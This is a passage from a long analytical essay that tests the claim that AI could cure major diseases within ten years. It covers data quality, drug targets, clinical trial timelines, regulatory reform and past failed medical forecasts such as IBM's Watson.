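Data are harder to use outside the areas that are easiest to study. A measurement made in one type of cell, at one dose, may not hold in another, and two laboratories sometimes get different answers from apparently the same experiment. Pooling their results can make a dataset larger but less reliable. The supplement to the article gives an example from Bender's earlier research on what makes a compound taste bitter. A statistical method compared bitter compounds with others and picked out fragments of sugar molecules as typical of the bitter ones. But many natural compounds happen both to contain sugars and to taste bitter, so the result mostly reflected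 which compounds were in the collection. A chemist can spot that mistake at once, but the same kind of error is much harder to see when the question is which of 20,000 genes drives a disease.

Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a widely read blog on drug discovery, is even more pessimistic about such data. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes him as writing that nobody knows how it can be cleaned up and sorted for AI, and that "we don't even know if it can be". If he is right, much of what laboratories have already measured may never be of much use to AI, and researchers would have to measure it again.

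Bender's group call the evidence that AI has made a difference in the clinic "disappointingly limited". Primack and Rychlewski note that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and very few of the resulting medicines have got beyond Phase II. A drug designed in 2022 would normally still be in trials, but, as they point out, many promoters of AI had said the process would become much shorter. That is a fair criticism of those promoters. It counts for less against Amodei, because it concerns the tools that drug companies had up to 2026, and his 5 to 10 years start only when powerful AI arrives.

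The group also explain how an AI model can improve without helping anyone. Two models may get the same overall score in a standard comparison even though one is good at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other at rejecting dangerous ones. A project that needs the first will gain little from the second. They therefore want companies to check whether a model changes decisions, such as which experiment to run or which weak programme to stop. Few of the impressive numbers that AI companies publish measure this.

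### Crowded targets and missing biology

Daphne Koller is harder to dismiss as someone who underrates AI. She taught computer science at Stanford for almost 20 years and in 2018 founded insitro, a company that uses machine learning to discover drugs. In her August 2026 essay *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*, she expects AI to transform medicine eventually, but argues that people don't yet understand human biology well enough for a clever AI to find cures hidden in what they know.

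Koller divides drug development into three tasks: finding a mechanism that drives the disease, making a drug that acts on it, and showing that the drug helps patients. AI has made its most visible progress on the second task. Koller describes an industry that has become good at making keys, often for the wrong locks. If drugs often target the wrong mechanism, making them faster would mainly produce faster failures.

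DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒，下一代药物发现还缺1000倍数据* (2026), a Chinese summary of her essay, reports that in the ten years to 2024 the number of active drug programmes rose from about 11,000 to 21,000, while the number of new targets entering development each year fell from about 100 to 30. About a quarter of this work now goes to fewer than 40 targets, each with more than 50 drugs directed against it. The 2001 forecast was for at least ten times as many targets.

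Crowding also has a commercial explanation. A company that sees a rival earn billions from a weight-loss drug has good reason to make another one, even if it knows of promising new targets. Koller's figures alone therefore can't establish that companies have run out of targets whose biology they trust, though they do show that cheaper molecules have not led companies to explore more widely.

Koller also probably blames failed trials too much on the choice of target. According to DeepTech深科技, she attributes the high failure rate in human trials to choosing the wrong mechanism. Shaywitz points out that a drug can also fail because too little of it reaches the tissue or because the trial was badly designed, as Koller acknowledges in her own review of the evidence. He still thinks her broader point is sound, since a drug is much more likely to succeed if there is strong evidence that its target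 drives the disease.

That evidence has to show cause and effect, and most biological data do not. If patients with a disease have high levels of some protein, the protein may be causing the disease, or the disease may be raising the protein. In the second case, a drug that lowers the protein will not treat the disease. Koller has described how insitro dropped a target that its AI had ranked highly because the data behind the ranking could not establish a cause.

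To tell the two apart, researchers have to run a perturbation experiment, in which they change something, such as switching off a gene, and watch what happens. The largest collections of cell data cover hundreds of millions of cells, but scientists observed most of them without changing anything. Koller estimates that a reasonably complete map of causes would need about 1,000 times as much data as exists today. She has an interest in saying so, because insitro has spent eight years and much of the roughly $800 million it has raised on producing such data. Its drugs are only now approaching their first human trials, so her method has no more evidence from patients than the methods she criticises.

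### The replies to Amodei in November 2026

These arguments were already circulating when Anthropic released its roadshow video, and they reappeared in the replies along with a lot of abuse. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects many of the replies. Several people compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos. One journalist asked what the difference was. Holmes misled investors about what her machines could already do, whereas Amodei made a forecast. A forecast can be reckless, but the comparison doesn't show how hard it is to cure cancer.

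Other replies were verdicts from people who know medicine well. Eric Topol, an American cardiologist who has written for years about the benefits of AI, called the goal "unattainable" and said curing all these diseases in ten years was impossible. Lauterbach, also a doctor, used the same word about cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness. Topol's opinion carries extra weight because he describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health care. But "impossible" is a strong word for something that depends on a technology nobody has yet seen at full strength, and readers can't check the reasoning behind either verdict from the verdict alone.

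David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, thought the promise was "not likely" to come true, because "the map of biology is still largely a blank page" and because proof from randomised trials in people takes the longest. He expected progress to be "steady and incremental". A month earlier he had said on a podcast that people might know only 10% of biology, according to DeepTech深科技's *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长，人类可能只掌握10%的生物学知识* (2026).

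The most detailed reply came from Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drug company Novartis. He has also sat on Anthropic's board since April 2026, according to 自由時報's *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀！諾華執行長：新藥研發有望從12年縮短至8年* (2026), so he was contradicting his fellow company leader, Anthropic's chief executive, days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He told the Financial Times that people understand perhaps 5% of what happens in the human body. He said AI models learn programming and language better because people understand those subjects far better.

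Nobody measured these percentages. Ricks said 10% and Narasimhan 5%, while Rich Law, another critic in Marcus's collection, wrote that data exist for less than 1% of biology. No one knows how much biology there is to understand, so the figures can only be impressions that most of it is missing. Doctors also don't always need to understand the biology to treat patients effectively. They used aspirin for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they have given lithium to people with bipolar disorder since the mid-20th century without a settled explanation of why it helps.

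Narasimhan's forecasts are more useful because they can be compared with Amodei's. *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* (赵, 2026) reports that Novartis finds AI saves the most time before human trials, where it can take up to two years off a stage that averages four. It also reports Narasimhan's forecast that within ten years AI will cut the average development time from 12 years to 8. He hopes the share of drugs that succeed after entering human trials will rise from 8% to 12%.

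Each of those changes is an improvement by a factor of 1.5. If companies kept the same number of projects going, they would finish 1.5 times as many each year, and 1.5 times as large a share would succeed:

1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

The industry would then produce 2.25 times as many new drugs a year as now, but only at the end of the decade. If the pace rose evenly until then, it would average about 1.6 times today's, and the decade would yield roughly 16 years' worth of new drugs. In his essay, Amodei promises 50 to 100 years of progress in ten years or less. Someone who trusts Narasimhan would therefore discount the size of that promise by between two-thirds and five-sixths. This calculation treats all new drugs as equally valuable, though a cure for Alzheimer's would be worth more than dozens of ordinary drugs. Even so, producing 2.25 times as many drugs a year would be a larger improvement than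 genomics or high-throughput screening brought.

Narasimhan told the newspaper that the truth probably lies between the hopes of AI companies and the scepticism of his own industry, and that he and the AI companies disagree about how long it will take to fill the gaps in knowledge. He thinks regulators might ask for less testing if researchers could show that they can reliably predict how a drug will behave in people. For now, he sees no way to avoid testing in animals and then in humans.

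### Whether AI could run the missing experiments

The optimists' obvious answer is that AI can help collect any missing data. Amodei's virtual biologist is meant to run experiments, so it could start by filling those gaps. Aviv Regev, who leads early research at the drug company Genentech, describes a version of this already under way. Laboratories produce very large datasets, AI fills in what they could not measure and suggests what to measure next, and each round improves the model. Regev told Nuwer (2026), in *Aviv Regev*, that the aim is a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell will behave.

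This is a good answer for experiments on cells. Koller's own company works in much the same way, using AI to choose which genes to alter in human cells and feeding the results back into its models. Laboratories would also close her thousandfold gap in only ten years if they doubled the world's stock of perturbation data every year, or in three if AI and robots let them increase it tenfold every year. They may not have to close it at all. "We don't need a universal causal model in order to make medicines," Koller writes, because researchers can concentrate on the part of biology that matters for one disease.

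The answer is weaker where the missing knowledge is about whole people. Researchers can switch off thousands of genes in cells in a dish, but they are not allowed to do that in a patient's brain. Koller accepts that automated laboratories are valuable, but warns that if their measure of success isn't firmly tied to patient benefit, running them faster will only make them better at the wrong thing. Ten times as many experiments of that kind would belong in the second column of the table above.

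AI could also work on the connection between laboratory results and results in patients. Researchers can check how well a new laboratory test predicts by trying it on old drugs whose results in patients they already know. This takes weeks, while a new trial would take years. They can also learn from people born with unusual versions of a gene, who provide something like a natural experiment. Shaywitz adds that a reliable pattern can be useful even when nobody can explain it. A tireless and very capable AI should be good at all of this work, and the sceptics give this too little weight.

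But checking a test against old drugs requires some drugs that worked, and the diseases with the worst tests have the fewest of these. Researchers have plenty of effective drugs for high blood pressure and many for cancer. For Alzheimer's they have hundreds of failures and a few drugs that slow the disease modestly, so they could learn which tests wrongly predict success, but little about which can identify a cure.

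A company that invents a drug can patent it and keep most of the profit, but a better test for choosing drugs soon helps its competitors too. Scannell sees this as one reason drug companies invest too little in such tests, and Shaywitz suggests that charities and governments may have to fund them. AI companies may have a stronger motive to fund them than either writer allows for. A firm that sells the same model to most large drug makers profits when all of them choose better, and Anthropic is now building its own laboratories.

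## The case for trusting the direction but not the dates

Some people who expect AI to do a great deal for medicine still don't believe the predicted dates. They think Amodei may be right that AI will find much better drugs, but they expect that how soon patients get them will depend on trials, regulators, money and health services. They would heavily discount a promise of cures by 2036, much more than a promise of eventual cures.

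In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan map this position by rating people's views on two scales: how seriously they take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable AI and its effects. They place many AI chief executives high on the first scale and low on the second, and give the compressed century as an example. That is a little unfair to Amodei, whose essay lists several such obstacles.

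Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who point out that trials take years and stop there. They agree that trials are the obstacle, but think the first useful step is to ask whether drug testing could be faster. They don't answer that question, but people who know drug development better have tried to.

### A trial's chance of success and its speed

Ruxandra Teslo has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project. She wrote *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) in reply to Amodei's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei answered that trials would become much faster as AI designed better drugs, and suggested they might take one year.

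Teslo thinks this answer confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. The chance of success depends mostly on the drug, and she puts it at about 10% for a drug entering human trials. Speed is how long the trial takes once researchers decide to run it. Even if they are sure the drug works, they have to recruit perhaps a thousand patients at ten hospitals, satisfy the regulator, ship the drug and wait to see what happens to the people who take it.

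AI would need data from many more trials before it could predict with near certainty which drugs work and so make trials a formality. Teslo argues that AI could only reach that certainty by learning from a great deal of data about people, because results in cells and animals are such a poor guide. Much of that data comes from early trials, which researchers run partly to learn how a drug and a disease behave in the human body.

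### What happened with osteoporosis

Teslo's best evidence comes from osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can imitate it well in rats by removing their ovaries, which makes them lose bone much as these women do. Drugs that help the rats usually help people too. In Phase III, 83.7% of osteoporosis programmes succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases.

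The field therefore already has a laboratory test that predicts results in patients, which the sceptics say most of medicine lacks. It also has millions of potential customers. Yet Teslo counts only two drugs in late-stage development. She blames the trials, which have to show that a drug prevents fractures. Even women at high risk don't break bones very often, and the number of fractures depends on falls and age as well as on the drug. So companies typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

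The cost of trials is probably not the only reason for the lack of new osteoporosis drugs. Doctors already have several cheap ones, so a new drug has to be much better before insurers will pay much more for it. The case still shows that a high chance of success is not enough to make trials short or attract investment.

It is weaker evidence against Amodei, because a drug can be very likely to work and still work only moderately well, and he was talking about drugs with much larger effects. Suppose that 2% of women who don't take a new drug have a fracture each year, and that a trial puts 1,000 women in each group. After a year, about 20 women in the untreated group will have had a fracture. If the drug prevents a quarter of fractures, about 15 women in the treated group will have had one, and chance could easily explain the difference. If the drug prevents 95% of fractures, only about 1 woman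 in the treated group will have had one, and the researchers will have a clear answer within a year.

Trials can move quickly when a drug works very well. In their podcast *Hard Drugs* (2025), Saloni Dattani and Jacob Trefethen discuss AZT, an early HIV drug. Researchers stopped its Phase II trial early after 19 patients had died in the placebo group and only one in the treated group. Trefethen also cites imatinib, a leukaemia drug that did so well in Phase II that the American regulator approved it before Phase III had finished, about three years after the first patient received it. Trefethen rightly takes this as a reason for optimism about AI, but three years is still much longer than Amodei's figure of one year.

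A large benefit also doesn't show that a drug is safe. Dattani points out that researchers run large trials partly to find rare side effects and people whom the drug doesn't help. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people. That may be good enough for a dying patient, but if ten million healthy people took the drug to prevent a disease, it could still harm up to about 10,000 of them.

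Merck's trial of the osteoporosis drug odanacatib enrolled about 16,000 women. In 2012 the company decided to end the trial early because the drug was clearly preventing fractures. Four years later it abandoned the drug, after further analysis showed that odanacatib raised the risk of stroke. Trefethen thinks it will be harder to use AI to get around safety testing than tests of whether a drug works, especially for drugs that prevent disease, and Amodei's hopes for Alzheimer's rest on prevention.

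### What instant discovery would save

A simple calculation shows how much the later steps matter. Suppose it takes four years to discover a drug, seven to test it in people and one for the regulator to review it. Seven years is the typical time in human testing according to MIT Technology Review, as quoted in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026); the other two numbers are round guesses. The whole process takes 12 years. If AI made discovery instant, it would take eight, and the speed-up would be

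12 / 8 = 1.5.

No improvement in discovery alone could do better than that, because the other eight years would remain.

| | Discovery | Trials | Review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 7 years | 1 year | 12 years | None |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 1.5 times |
| Instant discovery, trials half as long | 0 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.7 times |
| Today's discovery, one-year trials | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 times |
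| Instant discovery, one-year trials | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 times |

Even with instant discovery and the one-year trials Amodei suggested, each drug would reach patients only six times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, trials and review together could take only a little over 14 months.

The speedup is smaller if we use the trade group's average of 10.5 years from Phase I to approval. Adding four years of discovery brings the total to 14.5 years, so instant discovery would make the process only about 1.4 times as fast.

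Narasimhan of Novartis forecasts the same speed-up for the drug industry, but he credits AI with cutting at most two years from the work before human trials. So he must already be assuming that the trials or regulatory review will get faster.

### More drugs and earlier drugs

AI could increase the number of drugs that reach patients each year without shortening the time each drug takes. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials every year and 10% succeed. If AI raised the success rate to 40%, regulators would eventually approve 40 drugs a year instead of 10, even if trials took as long as they do now.

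But they would not do so soon. If the better drugs started trials in 2027 and needed eight years for testing and review, the first of them would win approval in 2035. From 2027 to 2034, regulators would still be approving 10 drugs a year from the old pipeline. In 2035 and 2036 they would approve 40 a year. The total for the decade would be

8 × 10 + 2 × 40 = 160,

compared with 100 without AI. AI would have quadrupled the success rate, but the decade would bring only 1.6 times as many new drugs. The next decade would bring 400.

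Companies would also have to pay for more large trials. At the trade group's success rates, about 15 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I reach Phase III. Suppose the Phase III success rate rose to the level seen in osteoporosis, and regulators still approved 91% of the applications they received. To get 40 approvals, companies would then have to put about 52 drugs through Phase III, around three and a half times as many as now. They would waste less money on failures but would have to find far more patients and doctors.

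Some of the promises need only this increase in volume. Altman's prediction at the White House that diseases will be cured "at an unprecedented rate" could come true in the 2040s even if trials get no shorter. Chris Boshoff, chief scientific officer at the drug company Pfizer, has a goal of the same kind. He wants to double the number of promising drugs that the company can successfully test in late-stage studies, Newsroom America reports. He says AI is arriving at Pfizer gradually and "creeping into everything we are doing every day".

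The roadshow sentence depends on speed, because it gives a date less than ten years away. So does Hassabis's forecast, though his wording is looser. The compressed century depends on both speed and volume. Four times as many drugs a year would give 40 years' worth in a decade if the increase began at once, which is still short of Amodei's 50 to 100. With the eight-year wait, it would give 16. Speed matters most to people who are already ill, while those who fall ill in 2045 would benefit almost as much from volume as from speed.

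### Measuring something sooner

The most direct way to shorten a long trial is to use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that researchers accept in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Cancer researchers may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. HIV researchers can measure how much virus is in the blood.

Vaccines against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, show how well this can work. The cancer takes many years to develop, so researchers looked for earlier signs of the disease, including cell changes that can lead to cancer. The vaccines prevented these signs. Dattani says that in Scotland, a generation of women who could get the vaccine at school has had no cervical cancer, whereas earlier generations had dozens of cases or more.

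Shorter trials also attract investment. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the date a company applies for it, usually before trials begin, so each year of testing is a year of protected sales lost. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers with solid tumours. The American regulator had accepted surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Private investment in blood cancers was 112% higher. The endpoints may not explain the whole gap, because the two kinds of cancer differ in other ways. Blood, for example, is much easier to sample than a tumour in the pancreas. The study estimated that getting a drug to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. If that effect compounds, getting it there three years sooner would raise investment by 23% to 86%.

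A surrogate can also mislead. In the late 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a known warning sign of sudden death. When researchers ran a large trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on placebo.

For Alzheimer's, the obvious candidate is amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Dattani says she still doesn't know whether the plaques cause the disease or merely accompany it. In 2021 the FDA approved the drug aducanumab because it removed plaques, although the agency's advisers doubted that patients benefited. The drug's maker discontinued it three years later.

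Trefethen hopes that AI will find better surrogates by combining many measurements that no person would think to put together. He accepts that researchers would then have to check each surrogate in new patients and show that changing it changes the disease. They also need patients who will let them take the measurements. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Trefethen works, has funded Alzheimer's trials in which researchers wanted spinal fluid samples after two years. Giving them is painful, and fewer people signed up. Some trials switched to blood tests, which are easier on patients but give researchers, and any AI, less information.

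Getting a surrogate accepted can take as long as developing a drug. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted in osteoporosis trials, so that companies would not have to wait for fractures. The obstacles were commercial and regulatory rather than scientific. The data belonged to many different companies, none had much reason to pay for a result its competitors could use, and the regulator's process was long and hard to follow. AI could have analysed the collected data in days, but someone would still have had to persuade the companies to share them. If getting an Alzheimer's surrogate accepted took 12 years from now, it would happen in late 2038, two years after the roadshow deadline.

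### Getting permission to start

Reformers have done most to shorten the beginning of the process. In the United States, a company usually has to satisfy both an ethics board and the national regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before it can give a new drug to people for the first time. The application to the FDA is called an Investigational New Drug application (IND).

Australia requires much less of this double checking. For most early trials, an ethics committee with scientific expertise reviews the plan, and the company only has to notify the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. Teslo reports that companies there can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States, though this is a rough impression from informal interviews with industry leaders. She would like the FDA to adopt a similar system for most ordinary drugs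 and keep closer control of riskier ones, such as new gene therapies.

In 2026 the FDA took a step in that direction. Karim Mikhail, a senior FDA official, writes in the agency's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that Phase I trials can take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. He says companies often submit far more data than the agency needs because its requirements are unclear and they fear it will stop their trial. In June the agency specified the manufacturing information it wants at this stage. According to the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), companies that submit only this information can save 6 to 12 months.

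In September the FDA also launched a pilot in which hospitals and other research institutions help companies prepare their applications. Reviewers look at each part as it arrives, so companies can correct problems before the formal 30-day review. The agency took applications to join the pilot until 30 October 2026. Its acting commissioner has since described significant public interest, according to the professional society RAPS in *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. The pilot is too new to have shown whether it saves time.

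Two other FDA projects are at a similarly early stage. One is a pilot of real-time clinical trials. Dan Schell found in *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot* that questions about its governance and oversight remain open. The other is a proposed pilot to test whether AI can improve early trials. RAPS reports in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* that companies and academics have asked the agency to clarify the pilot's goals and how it will measure success.

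If these reforms work as well as anyone hopes, cutting a two-year Phase I trial to nine months would save 15 months, and clearer requirements would save up to 12 more. Saving all 27 months would shorten a 12-year process to 9.75 years, making it about 1.2 times as fast. The big trials at the end would take as long as before. Mikhail himself says that even after the FDA lets a trial go ahead, ethics reviews, hospital contracts and the search for patients still cause delays.

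The reforms could do more good by letting researchers learn from more early trials. If an AI uses the results of each early trial to propose a better drug, a decade allows five rounds with two-year trials and thirteen with nine-month trials. The extra rounds could greatly improve the drugs that enter the larger trials, even though the reforms would barely shorten those trials.

### Why the COVID-19 vaccines were so fast

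The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that large trials don't have to take years. Companies enrolled 30,000 to 40,000 people in each of the main trials and had results within a year of starting.

Dattani gives several reasons. Many people wanted to take part, so recruitment was quick. The virus was so common that unvaccinated volunteers soon began to catch it. Companies ran different phases at the same time instead of one after another. Regulators examined the data and the factories while the trials were still running. Operation Warp Speed, an American government programme, gave companies enough money to start large trials before they knew the results of small ones.

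The spread of the virus sped up the trials a great deal, and nobody can reproduce it for most diseases. Pfizer's main trial needed only 170 cases of COVID-19 for its final result, and these occurred in less than four months. In a trial of a hepatitis C vaccine, cases were rare and volunteers were hard to find, and Trefethen says researchers took six years to conclude that the vaccine probably didn't work.

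Researchers can sometimes avoid this wait by deliberately infecting volunteers. Dattani estimates that an ordinary trial to test whether a Zika vaccine prevents birth defects might need hundreds of thousands of people, while a deliberate-infection trial would need a few hundred at most. This approach cannot help with cancer or Alzheimer's, because doctors cannot give a volunteer either disease on a chosen day and then cure it.

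Spending more money and overlapping trial phases would work for other diseases too. Teslo is right that a drug's chance of success and the speed of its trials are different things, but a high enough chance of success could make trials faster by making it less wasteful to overlap the phases. Only 29% of drugs now pass Phase II, so if companies started Phase III without waiting for the result, they would waste 71 of every 100 large trials. If AI raised the pass rate to 80%, they would waste only 20, and many companies might pay for those to bring a drug to market two or three years earlier.

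### From approval to patients

Hepatitis C also shows that a cure can exist for years without ending a disease. Scientists identified the virus in the 1980s, and the first of the modern cures, which take about three months, arrived in 2011. Trefethen says that more than 10% of people in Egypt probably once had the infection, and that Egypt cut this to near zero within a few years by screening people and treating those who tested positive. Other countries have the same drugs and could borrow the money to do this, but most have not.

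Trefethen expects the cost of delivery to depend on the type of treatment. Factories can make many ordinary pills very cheaply. Gene therapies and organ transplants need expensive facilities and experts on site, so he thinks many countries will have to become richer before they can offer them widely. He is therefore most hopeful about AI finding new uses for old pills. A recent schizophrenia treatment began that way. In the 1990s researchers tested the drug xanomeline for Alzheimer's and noticed that patients had fewer hallucinations, but it made many people sick and the company shelved it. Others later combined it with a drug that blocks the side effects in the gut, and the combination won approval in 2024. An AI that reads old trial reports might spot such an opportunity decades sooner.

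Neither Dattani nor Trefethen thinks AI will cure all disease within ten years. Trefethen is more hopeful and expects sudden advances in some fields. He admits that large numbers of AI scientists working together could bring progress nobody can predict today, but he thinks problems of manufacturing, delivery and money would remain.

### Whether AI could find a way round institutions

Someone who expects powerful AI might say that this underestimates it, because a system that can cure cancer should also be able to design better trials and find a legal route past slow regulators. A commenter on the essay *The costs of caution* suggests that AI might develop extremely reliable ways to check a drug without human trials. Regulators might then change their rules, or patients might buy the drug in countries that already allow it. Amodei similarly argued to Patel that regulators in rich countries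 find it hard to hold back a product that is clearly the best and would earn a lot of money.

Evidence that AI can predict trial results could build up faster than one might think, because hundreds of trials report every year. An AI company could publish its predictions for trials already under way and find out within a year or two how many were right. If it predicted nearly all of them correctly, including surprising failures, regulators would have a good reason to ask for smaller trials. Amodei's critics rarely suggest this test, though people would learn far more from it than from more forecasts.

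However, its results would mostly concern drugs that people had designed, and might provide little evidence about a new kind of treatment. They would also provide little evidence about harms that affect one patient in thousands or appear only after ten years. The publication Transformer notes that researchers have to collect some of the data they need "at the pace of natural aging". To learn to predict such harms, an AI would first need records of people who had taken similar drugs for ten years.

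Buying drugs abroad would help some patients but would not eliminate a common disease. Most insurers would not pay for an unapproved drug, and most people cannot afford to travel for treatment. If patients took the drug outside a trial, researchers would also find it harder to tell whether it worked.

Institutions can change quickly when enough people want them to. In the late 1980s AIDS activists pushed the FDA to give dying patients earlier access to experimental drugs, and in 1992 the agency created a faster route to approval based on surrogate endpoints. Within months of the pandemic's start, regulators changed how they worked. A few spectacular AI-designed cures might create similar pressure. But those cures would first have to get through the current system, so the pressure would probably come too late to help much in meeting the 2036 deadline.

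The commenter's example shows why a person can accept most of this and still reject the dates. In the example, AI arrives in 2035 and patients get a cure for cancer in 2040 instead of 2200, even with years of human trials. If trials and regulators took ten years longer, the cure would arrive in 2050, still 150 years sooner than without AI. But someone diagnosed in 2041 could die because of the delay.

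## What past promises of medical breakthroughs came to

For decades, people have promised to transform medicine, often with the help of computers, and many of their deadlines have passed. Sceptics see this record as a reason to doubt what AI companies promise today. Optimists answer that nobody who made the earlier promises had a technology like AI. Judging between them requires knowing what was actually promised, because people tend to exaggerate the promises when they retell them.

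### Two deadlines for cancer

In February 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, then director of the National Cancer Institute, the main US agency for cancer research, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He hoped doctors would prevent many cancers, catch others early and control the rest for years, but he did not promise to cure every tumour.

About 557,000 Americans died of cancer in 2003 and about 596,000 in 2015. The population grew and aged over that period, and the age-adjusted death rate fell by about 17%. That decline spared many people, but it averaged roughly 1.5% a year, no faster than the long-run trend of about 2% that Amodei cites.

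In December 2015, Microsoft published forecasts by 16 of its researchers in *From AI and data science to cryptography*. Jasmin Fisher, who builds computer models of cancer, wrote that "ten years from now, cancer will be a solved problem", a deadline that has only just passed. Darrow (2015), in *Microsoft Researcher*, pointed out that she had avoided the word "cure".

The following September, newspapers reported the forecast as a promise by Microsoft. The Independent's *Microsoft will 'solve' cancer within the next 10 years* is typical, although the article quotes the head of Microsoft's biological computing group, Andrew Phillips, hoping only for "a smart molecular system that can detect disease". In its own summary, Microsoft put "solve" in quotation marks and gave no date. Fisher did repeat her timeline, saying "definitely within a decade", according to ICT&health's *Microsoft vows to 'solve'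 cancer within 10 years* (2016). By "solved" she meant that doctors would control cancer like any other chronic disease.

The forecast failed even by that gentler standard. About 70% of Americans with cancer now live at least five years after diagnosis, up from about half in the 1970s, but only about 13% of those with pancreatic cancer do. Cancer still kills more than 600,000 Americans a year. In its yearly progress report, the American Association for Cancer Research called cancer "an ongoing challenge" (AACR 2026). Its December review, *Cancer in 2026* (AACR 2026), lists welcome but ordinary advances, including new kinds of treatment and progress on preventive vaccines.

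Fisher's colleagues, writing at the same time and also looking ten years ahead, were far more accurate about software than Fisher was about cancer. On the same page, Li Deng correctly predicted that by 2026 AI would match or exceed people in several areas of speech and vision, and that ordinary people would use it throughout their daily lives. Chris Bishop's forecast of human-quality translation between all European languages came close. Lili Cheng's forecast that every schoolchild would learn to code did not come true.

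Promises of cures within ten years are still common. In June 2026 a drug company leader called curing certain cancers a "realistic" goal for the next decade (Stabile, 2026, *Cure for certain cancers is ‘realistic’ goal in next decade*). Limiting the promise to "certain" cancers makes it much safer, because doctors already cure most testicular cancers and most childhood leukaemias.

### Drugs from computers and drugs from genes

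In 1981 Fortune magazine put "Next Industrial Revolution: Designing Drugs by Computer at Merck" on its cover. People later remembered the article as promising that chemists would enter how a drug behaves in the body and the computer would produce the answer. Scientific American's *The golden age of computational materials science?* takes that version from stories told by veterans of the field, not from the article itself.

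A Discover piece from two months earlier was more modest. It said that only one in 8,000 compounds that companies screened reached the market, and that computers should improve those odds, possibly saving the industry "millions of dollars and thousands of man-hours". The biotech investor Bruce Booth quoted this passage in LifeSciVC's *Four Decades Of Hacking Biotech And Yet Biology Still Consumes Everything* (2017) and concluded that the huge savings promised in 1981 had not arrived. That seems a harsh verdict on the Discover passage, since computers have surely saved drug companies millions of dollars in 40 years.

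Computers did help produce drugs. *What has computer-aided molecular design ever done for drug discovery?* (Clark, 2006) describes six that reached the market. One of them, dorzolamide, began as a Merck compound that lowered pressure inside the eye. Merck's chemists used X-rays to see how the compound sat in its target, calculated which shapes the molecule preferred, and added a small group of atoms so that it would more easily take the shape that fit the target. Dorzolamide was approved in 1994, 13 years after the magazine cover, and had sales of $617 million in 2005. Booth adds three HIV drugs from 1995 and 1996, which belong to the class that turned AIDS into a disease people can live with for decades.

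These successes were too few to stop the long decline in drugs per research dollar. Clark also describes two newer compounds that researchers found by searching molecules on a computer. One, for anxiety, failed in Phase III trials later that year. The other, for arthritis, reached human trials about 28 months after the project began, which would still be fast today. More than twenty years later it has not reached the market, although another company has been testing a version of it against multiple sclerosis.

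On 26 June 2000, when scientists announced a first draft of the full human DNA sequence, President Clinton said it was conceivable that "our children's children will know the term cancer only as a constellation of stars", which would mean by about the middle of this century. In 2001 Francis Collins, who led the public genome project, and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted that by 2020 companies would be selling gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness, and that doctors would routinely take a molecular fingerprint of tumours.

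The forecast about tumours largely came true, at least in rich countries, and doctors now choose many cancer drugs based on the tumour's mutations. Genetics also led to a powerful new class of cholesterol drugs in 2015. But by 2020 it had changed the ordinary treatment of high blood pressure and mental illness very little. The 2001 forecast that the number of drug targets would grow at least tenfold was even less accurate. In his lecture *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Bender said there were 483 targets at the time of the forecast and about 667 in 2017, a rise of only 38%.

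The scientists who sequenced the human genome aimed to finish by 2005 and did so in April 2003. The sequence worked as promised as a research tool, but the medicine that people expected from it came late or only in part.

### Watson and the radiologists

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by beating two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* David Ferrucci, its lead scientist, warned colleagues that his team had built it to find patterns in words and predict answers to questions, and that it wasn't ready for general commercial use. "It wasn't the marketing message," he later said, quoted by Advisory Board (2021), a health care research firm. By 2015 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, was calling health care the company's "moonshot", according to *IBM CEO* (Slabodkin, 2015).

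At Davos in January 2017, Rometty said that by the end of that year Watson "will have figured out what causes 80% of cancers in the world", according to Kuo's (2017) account for the World Economic Forum. Either Kuo or Rometty may have garbled the claim. Later that year, IBM executives told the medical news site STAT that by year's end Watson would give treatment advice on 12 cancers that make up 80% of the world's cases. The percentage is the same, but advising on treatment is far easier than finding causes.

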